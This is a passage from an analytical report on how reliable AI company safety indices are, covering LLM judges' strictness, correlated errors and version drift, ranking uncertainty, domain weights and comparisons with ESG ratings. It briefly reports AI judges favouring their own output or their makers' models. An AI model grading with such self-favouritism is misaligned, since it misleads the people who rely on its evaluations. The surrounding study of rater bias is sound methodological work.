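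Agreement was this high partly because the raters all had a reference answer to check each response against. When three other experts had to choose the right type of response without a reference answer, their kappa was 0.84. Nobody has a reference answer for how well a company governs itself, so these results apply more to narrow, checkable indicators than to letter grades.

### Ten runs are not ten raters

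A model can give the same score every time and still be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Nine of the models were consistent enough that a single run had a reliability of at least 0.80. But the strictest model averaged 189 points below the human scores, and the most lenient averaged 30 points above. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed this difference in strictness.

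Models can also misuse the scale. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), an AI judge never gave the lowest rating and favoured the middle of the scale. A judge that avoids the lowest rating would be a poor choice for an index in which most companies fail a domain. Because models tend to give higher scores than experts, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) compares only the rankings.

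Sunkavalli's variances show how little repetition helps. Measured against the average of many such models, the typical error in an essay's score would be:

| Raters | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One model, one run | 98 points |
| One model, ten runs | 89 points |
| Ten models, one run each | 31 points |

Repeated runs remove only the random variation between runs. Ten different models do much better, but the table leaves out any error that all the models share.

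Shared errors can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the same formula as for correlated seed questions, the nine were worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent raters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

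Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included questions that divided them. But other tests also found correlated errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helps more than rewording the prompt. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that errors remain correlated across families, prompts and training seeds, and that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent votes.

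High agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), three models sorted readers' reasons for preferring one text over another. On the two most interpretive categories, the models agreed with each other more than people did, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.47 compared with 0.34 and 0.27. The models may have applied the definitions more carefully, or they may have shared a way of reading them.

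### When the model changes

People's standards usually drift gradually, but a software update can change an AI rater overnight. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions on the same essays:

| Change of model | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

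A fall of 133 points is 13% of the scale, which would be 0.57 points on the Future of Life Institute's 4.3-point scale. That is more than twice the average rise between the institute's two 2025 editions. One of the 12 models became unavailable during the study.

If a model update shifts every score equally, organisers can correct for it with fixed reference files, as they can for human drift. But an update can also change the ranking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only its reasons would not have noticed the problem.

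Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 scores before any switch. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, organisers can adjust the new ones. If the ranking of the items has changed, they need to re-score the old items, and if the model no longer distinguishes between items, they shouldn't use it.

Adjusting a model's scores to match the human average doesn't make them accurate. Sunkavalli did this for each model using 100 human-scored essays, and the typical error against the human scores fell only from 191 points to 160, because most of the error was disagreement about individual essays.

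### Models that grade their makers

In its November 2026 report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model might similarly favour its developer's other models or policies.

Emmerson and colleagues used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic as graders, and those two companies came top of their index. This could reflect favouritism, although the Future of Life Institute's human reviewers also put them top. People checked only 95 answers across 18 models, which is too few to rule it out.

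EmbodiSafety tested this more directly by having GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash each score the same five models. No score differed from GPT-5's by more than 1.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored Anthropic's model lower than the other two judges did. Gemini scored Google's model higher than the other two did, and 1.5 points above GPT-5's score in both halves of the test. Any favouritism was small, though the judges had little room for it when checking responses against a reference answer.

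Tempest-Walters's rule is to choose a judge from a different model family. That is difficult for an index of AI companies, because the companies it rates make nearly all the strongest models. Organisers could instead exclude each model from grading its own maker, but this creates a new problem. Suppose three companies all deserve 50, and their models mark 5 points high, accurately, and 5 points low:

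| Company | Scores from the other two models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the lenient model | 50, 45 | 47.5 |
| Maker of the accurate model | 55, 45 | 50 |
| Maker of the strict model | 55, 50 | 52.5 |

The company that made the strictest model ranks first because that model didn't grade it. Organisers would have to correct for how strictly each model grades before ranking the companies, which is possible here because each pair of models grades one company in common.

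Companies could also rewrite their policies until a particular model scores them highly. Zhang and Yang found no moderate or large gain of this kind over six rounds of revision, but a company could run thousands of rounds.

### Combining models and people

AI models are easiest to justify using to search for evidence that people have missed, because a researcher can check a quoted clause in minutes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index already uses them this way. But in the Barometer's case study, different agents searched in different places. On Brazil's rules for data sharing, Gemini concentrated on personal data law while ChatGPT covered several kinds of policy, and no agent found everything. Using several agents is therefore better than using one, and a person still needs to search too.

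A model could also act as a second scorer in an index with one researcher per country. Both should score before either has access to the other's answers. Because the model would score every country, its scores would provide a common link between researchers, who otherwise have no countries in common.

However, that link is only as reliable as the model's information about each country. A researcher who gives higher scores than the model may be lenient or may know something missing from the model's information, perhaps because the model is weaker in the local language. The same ambiguity arises with a bridge rater from abroad. It would be safer to have a second person review large differences than to adjust scores automatically.

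People should also check some of the scores that models agree on. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A review of only the questions on which the models disagreed would have missed all 29 errors.

Organisers could check for drift by keeping a copy of a model whose weights are public and having it score old and new files every year with the same prompt. The copy can't become stricter with experience, and no company can update or withdraw it. If the panel's grades fall while the model's scores stay level, the panel may have become stricter, or it may have noticed a new kind of risk that the model's scores don't reflect. Having the panel regrade some of last year's files would help organisers tell which.

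## What a composite safety index can support

Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, and three companies had failed. Whether the scores can support such statements depends on how easily a different panel, different weights or a little more evidence would have changed the rankings and failing grades.

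### From one grade to the final score

The individual grades from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are confidential, so outsiders have to assume how much they differ. Suppose the grades for one company in one domain have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the distance from a B to a C+. Suppose also that five reviewers grade each of the six domains, so that a company's overall score is an average of 30 grades.

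If a reviewer's error in one domain has nothing to do with their errors in the others, the standard error of the overall score is

$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{5 \times 6}} \approx 0.13$$

But a reviewer who thinks too highly of a company may overgrade it in every domain. In the extreme case, each of the five has a single opinion of the company and repeats it six times, and the standard error is

$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.31$$

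The gap between two companies' scores includes the errors in both scores, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or 0.18 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. By the usual 95% standard, a gap has to be about twice its standard error, 0.35 or 0.87, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The 0.01 gap between Z.ai in fifth place and Alibaba Cloud in sixth is therefore meaningless, because at least 95% of panels would put two equally good companies further apart than that. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is harder to judge. If the two deserved the same score, about 4% of panels would still put them at least that far apart in the first case, and about 39% in the second. The gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral is large enough to be reliable in either case.

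Counting how many companies are clearly ahead of or behind each one gives the places it could plausibly hold:

| Company | Score | Places if errors are independent | Places if views carry across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 3–8 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
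| xAI | 0.65 | 5–9 | 4–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7–9 | 4–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 7–9 | 5–9 |

In both cases the top three are clearly ahead of the bottom five. Hardly anything else survives in the last column.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. If a reviewer's errors in any two domains have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error is

$$0.7\sqrt{\frac{1+5\rho}{30}}$$

A correlation of only 0.03 is enough to make Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fall short of the 95% standard. The calculation is probably too pessimistic about the weakest companies, though, because F is the lowest possible grade, which leaves their reviewers less room to differ than the 0.7 implies.

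### Strict reviewers and failing grades

A reviewer who is equally strict with every company doesn't affect the ranking. If one of the five reviewers in each domain grades all nine companies half a point too low, every overall score falls by 0.1 and the gaps between companies stay the same. The 0.7 should therefore include only disagreement about particular companies.

A reviewer's strictness can change the letter grades even when it doesn't change the gaps between companies. If one of the five reviewers in each domain graded all nine companies half a point too low, every overall score would fall by 0.1, which would turn Google DeepMind's C into a C− and Meta's D+ into a D. Strictness changes the gaps too if the reviewer grades only some of the companies or reaches the bottom of the scale. A company that already has an F can't lose another half point, so its gap to the others shrinks.

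A failing grade depends on a cutoff score, so it is less secure than a place in the top three. xAI failed with 0.65, when a D− needs 0.7. It would have passed if five of its 30 assumed grades had been one step higher, such as a D+ instead of a D. The institute presents the three failures, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as evidence that inadequate safety is a global problem. The low scores in all three regions support that conclusion, but the count of one failure per region could easily have been different.

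The rank changes that Axios reported also started from a near tie. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 points and Meta sixth with 1.10, and only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Slightly different grades could have reversed their order. xAI's later drop of about half a point is better evidence of decline than its fall of three places.

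### Choosing the weights

The index weights its six domains equally, but a reader could reasonably weight existential safety more heavily than information sharing. One way to test how much the choice of weights matters is to leave out each domain in turn and rank the companies again.

The institute publishes domain results only as letters, but each letter covers a range of scores. A C−, for instance, means at least 1.7 and less than 2.0. Subtracting the possible values for a domain from a company's total gives the range of scores the company could have without that domain. The first four places stay the same whichever domain is left out, but the weights matter for lower places. Without the domain on current harms, Z.ai would score between 0.66 and 0.72, Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70, and xAI between 0.64 and 0.78, so xAI could rise from seventh place to fifth.

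Anthropic leads five of the six domains, so its first place is especially resistant to changes in the domain weights. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment had a very large weight. Anthropic's lead is therefore more sensitive to reviewers' errors than to the choice of weights.

Domains with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking, because a domain in which every company does badly can't separate them much. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, so that domain accounts for at most about 12% of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, even though it makes up a sixth of the score. For someone who cares mainly about extinction, that domain's grades are more useful than the overall score.

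SaferAI's rankings are more sensitive. Stelling and colleagues give their four areas equal weight, and small changes reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind:

| Weights | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| All four areas equal | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Risk treatment counts double | 21.0% | 21.8% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation left out | 19.3% | 20.3% |

Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI depends on the governance scores. Without them, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. Readers can work this out because SaferAI publishes numerical scores for each area.

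### When a strength offsets a weakness

An average lets a company make up for a failure in one domain with a good result in another. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index got an F in at least one domain. Meta, for example, got an F for existential safety and a D+ overall.

Letting a high score on one measure offset a low score on another is acceptable only if one practice can substitute for the other. A company with unusually good external testing may need less internal testing, but publishing its system prompts does not make up for having no plan to control a dangerous model.

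One alternative is the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that a very low score pulls the result down further. Suppose company A scores 2 in all six domains, and company B scores 4 in three and 0.5 in the other three:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Company B | 2.25 | 1.41 |

B comes first by the ordinary average and A by the geometric mean. The geometric mean works poorly with so many failing grades, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. An even stricter rule would rank each company by its worst domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie for first with a D+, Google DeepMind would be third with a D, and the other six would all have an F.

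In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani advises buyers of AI systems to set minimums for the overall score, for the score in each of his index's four areas, and for the share of indicators with evidence. A supplier with a good overall score could then still be ruled out by a low score in one area.

### When evidence is missing

The five companies that returned the Future of Life Institute's survey all ranked above the four that didn't. If returning the survey were unrelated to a company's score, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, skipped this one and fell three places.

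Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But their answers also give reviewers something to credit, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little about safety. Returning the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weights those ten equally, full marks on that indicator add about 0.07 points to the overall score, about seven times the gap between Z.ai, which returned the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

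Organisers can estimate what missing evidence would have shown instead of scoring it as zero or leaving it out. Estimating is safest when the gaps are accidental. If a company keeps quiet because it has nothing good to report, filling its gaps with the industry average will make it look too good. Mushkani therefore recommends that buyers use the score that counts missing evidence as zero, and that researchers report the range from zero to full credit.

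### The standard checks

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building an index, from defining the concept to presenting the results. One step is to recalculate the index with different indicators, treatments of missing data, scales, weights and rules for combining scores.

A computer can vary all the uncertain choices in an index together. *Sensitivity analysis*, part of the documentation for the index-building software COINr, describes the procedure. The analyst lists plausible alternatives for each choice. The software picks one alternative for each choice at random, with equal probability, then recalculates the ranking and repeats this many times. The range that contains 95% of a company's places is its *rank interval*. A further calculation shows which choices affect the ranking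 most.

Mushkani's index measures the stability of a ranking with *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of items:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Nine companies form 36 pairs. If a new set of weights only made Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, tau would be $(35-1)/36 = 0.94$. It would also be 0.94 if Anthropic and OpenAI had traded first place instead, because tau doesn't depend on where in the ranking neighbours swap. Any report of tau should therefore also list which companies changed places.

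These checks can create false confidence if they keep the ratings fixed, as in the Global Index on Responsible AI. For a panel, the computer should also draw a new set of reviewers in each round, at random from the real ones and with repeats allowed. It should keep each reviewer's grades together, because drawing grades one at a time would lose the effect of any general opinion a reviewer has of a company. With five to seven reviewers the intervals would be rough, but they would include the error from the choice of reviewers, which matters most for first place.

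The handbook warns that good methods can't fix an index built on a weak concept or on data with large measurement errors. If every reviewer believed the same misleading company document, the ranking could be wrong even if the rank intervals were narrow.

### When indices disagree

SaferAI scores Meta and Google DeepMind almost the same, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

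Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each index covers. SaferAI scores only the written framework, and Meta's has more explicit threat scenarios and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also considers safety research and other practices, where Google DeepMind does better. The researchers conclude that the assessments complement each other.

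SaferAI's past ratings offer some evidence that a company's rank depends on which documents are counted. In October 2024, when SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents, Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, according to Semafor. Meta overtook it in the next round, which counted only frameworks. But Meta had also improved its safety plans between the rounds, so the change in which documents counted may explain only part of the shift.

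Differences in coverage can't fully explain why the two assessments disagree. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own safety frameworks domain, but its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C there and Meta a C−. The companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, which may account for the difference. The reviewers may also have read or weighted the same commitments differently.

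Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ranking and the AI Safety Index. Among those five, the places are:

| Company | SaferAI | Winter 2025 index | Summer 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The *rank correlation* between two lists of $n$ companies is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

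where $d$ is the difference between a company's two places. For SaferAI and the Winter 2025 index, the squared differences add up to 6, so $r = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. That sounds like good agreement, but shuffling five companies at random would produce at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. For the Summer 2026 index the correlation is 0.9. The whole rise comes from Meta and xAI changing places, after a winter edition in which they were 0.07 points apart.

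The two indices also aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI collected, and gets some of its information on safety research from AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI missed a document, the institute's reviewers may have missed it too.

A company can rank very differently depending on what is measured. Wang, Huang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first of 16 companies for keeping its promises to the White House, with a score of 83.3%. It came second in the AI Safety Index, but was in the bottom two of the six companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored every year. These results could all be correct because they measure different things, and a headline that called OpenAI "first for AI safety" or "near the bottom" would misstate what each index measures.

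### What company ratings for investors show

Investors have dealt for much longer with conflicting ESG ratings, which agencies sell and which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55. Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at about 0.99.

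The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as corruption and product safety. They estimated how much weight each agency gave each category, then split the difference between any two ratings into three parts:

$$\text{difference} = \text{scope} + \text{measurement} + \text{weights}$$

Scope is the part of the disagreement that comes from categories only one agency covers. To isolate measurement, the researchers applied the same weights to both agencies' scores in the categories both cover. The remaining disagreement was due to weights. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

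Most of the disagreement would have remained even if the agencies had all agreed on weights, because they were giving the same company different scores for what was supposed to be the same thing.

The shares of disagreement attributed to scope, measurement and weights depend partly on how broad the categories are. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. The researchers treat this as a difference in measurement, but it could equally be called a difference in scope. They note that if they had matched only identical indicators, scope would have explained all of the disagreement. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weights explained little of the disagreement in either calculation.

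Nobody can run the same analysis on AI indices yet, because they share too few companies and the Future of Life Institute doesn't publish scores for individual indicators. The case of Meta and Google DeepMind suggests that all three parts matter for AI indices too. Scope seems to explain most of the gap between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and doubling one weight reverses SaferAI's order. The weights may matter more for AI companies than for the 924 companies in the study, because many AI companies have almost the same score.

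Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, which accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores after they allowed for the company and the category. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of subjects, so one analyst's general impression of a company affects its scores in every category. Another is that some agencies won't give a company a good score if it leaves the relevant question blank on their questionnaire.

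This result suggests a value for the unknown correlation in the error calculation. In the ESG data, the halo effect explained 15% of the variation and another 38% remained unexplained. If AI reviewers' disagreements divide in the same proportions, about $0.15/(0.15+0.38) = 0.28$ of the variance in a reviewer's errors is shared across domains. The standard error would then be about 0.20 for an overall score and about 0.28 for the gap between two companies. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would no longer be clear, but both companies would remain well ahead of Meta. This is only a rough guide, because ESG agencies and individual professors may behave very differently.

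### Can conflicting indices still improve companies?

Disagreement between indices can weaken the pressure on companies to improve. If a company improves but its score rises on only one of three indices, it has less reason to keep improving. Berg and colleagues make this argument about ESG ratings, and *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) likewise warns that conflicting ratings discourage companies that are trying to improve. A company may also focus on the index where a high score is easiest to get and ignore the rest.

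Requiring every index to use the same method would be a poor solution. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standardising ESG ratings would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They also find useful information in ESG scores despite the noise. Berg (2025) favours standard rules for what companies disclose but not for how raters interpret it. He notes that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single outcome to test them against. AI safety ratings have much the same problem, so some disagreement will persist however carefully people build them.

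For AI companies, the strongest argument for having several indices is the detail they provide. A company can act on a list of missing practices even if its overall rank is unreliable. When two indices identify the same missing practice, that finding is better supported, even if their rankings conflict. When one company publishes a commitment, its competitors find it harder to call that commitment impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

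The evidence that this pressure works is mixed. Companies disclosed new information for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause development while the Future of Life Institute was grading them. They might have weakened those pledges further without an index, but we can't tell because there is no ungraded group of similar companies to compare them with.

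Stein-Perlman (2025) describes AI Lab Watch's scores and weights as "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the site's words more than its numbers. When a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why there were so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. That defence is fair when readers can click on any score to see the basis for it, but weaker once a newspaper has copied only the ranks.

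### What an index should publish

Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) is a good model because it lists SaferAI's criteria, their weights, and every company's scores. On four equally weighted questions about decision-making, Anthropic got 44% and xAI 40%. A reader who thinks naming an owner for each risk should count double can recalculate and find xAI ahead, 47% to 40%.

A company or country index should publish at least:

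- **Scores for every indicator and domain, as numbers, with their weights.** Where reviewers choose their own weights, they could report them without giving their names.
- **How far the raters differed.** The number of raters per item, their typical disagreement in points and the correlation of each rater's errors across domains would replace the assumptions in the error calculation above.
- **How much evidence was missing.** Each score should come with its coverage and its lowest and highest possible values, as in the AI Pluralism Index.
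- **A rank interval for every company or country.** It should reflect different raters as well as different weights. Items that the index can't separate should share a place.
- **What changed since the last edition.** The AI Pluralism Index plans to list changes in method separately from new evidence about companies.
- **Ties between the raters and the rated.** SaferAI helped to write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of 12. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but it belongs beside the score.

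Most of this would take little work, because the organisers already have the data. The rank intervals would change news coverage the most. Under the independent-error assumption, xAI's fall from fourth to seventh in the Summer 2026 index would have been a fall from a five-way tie for fourth to a three-way tie for fifth with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.
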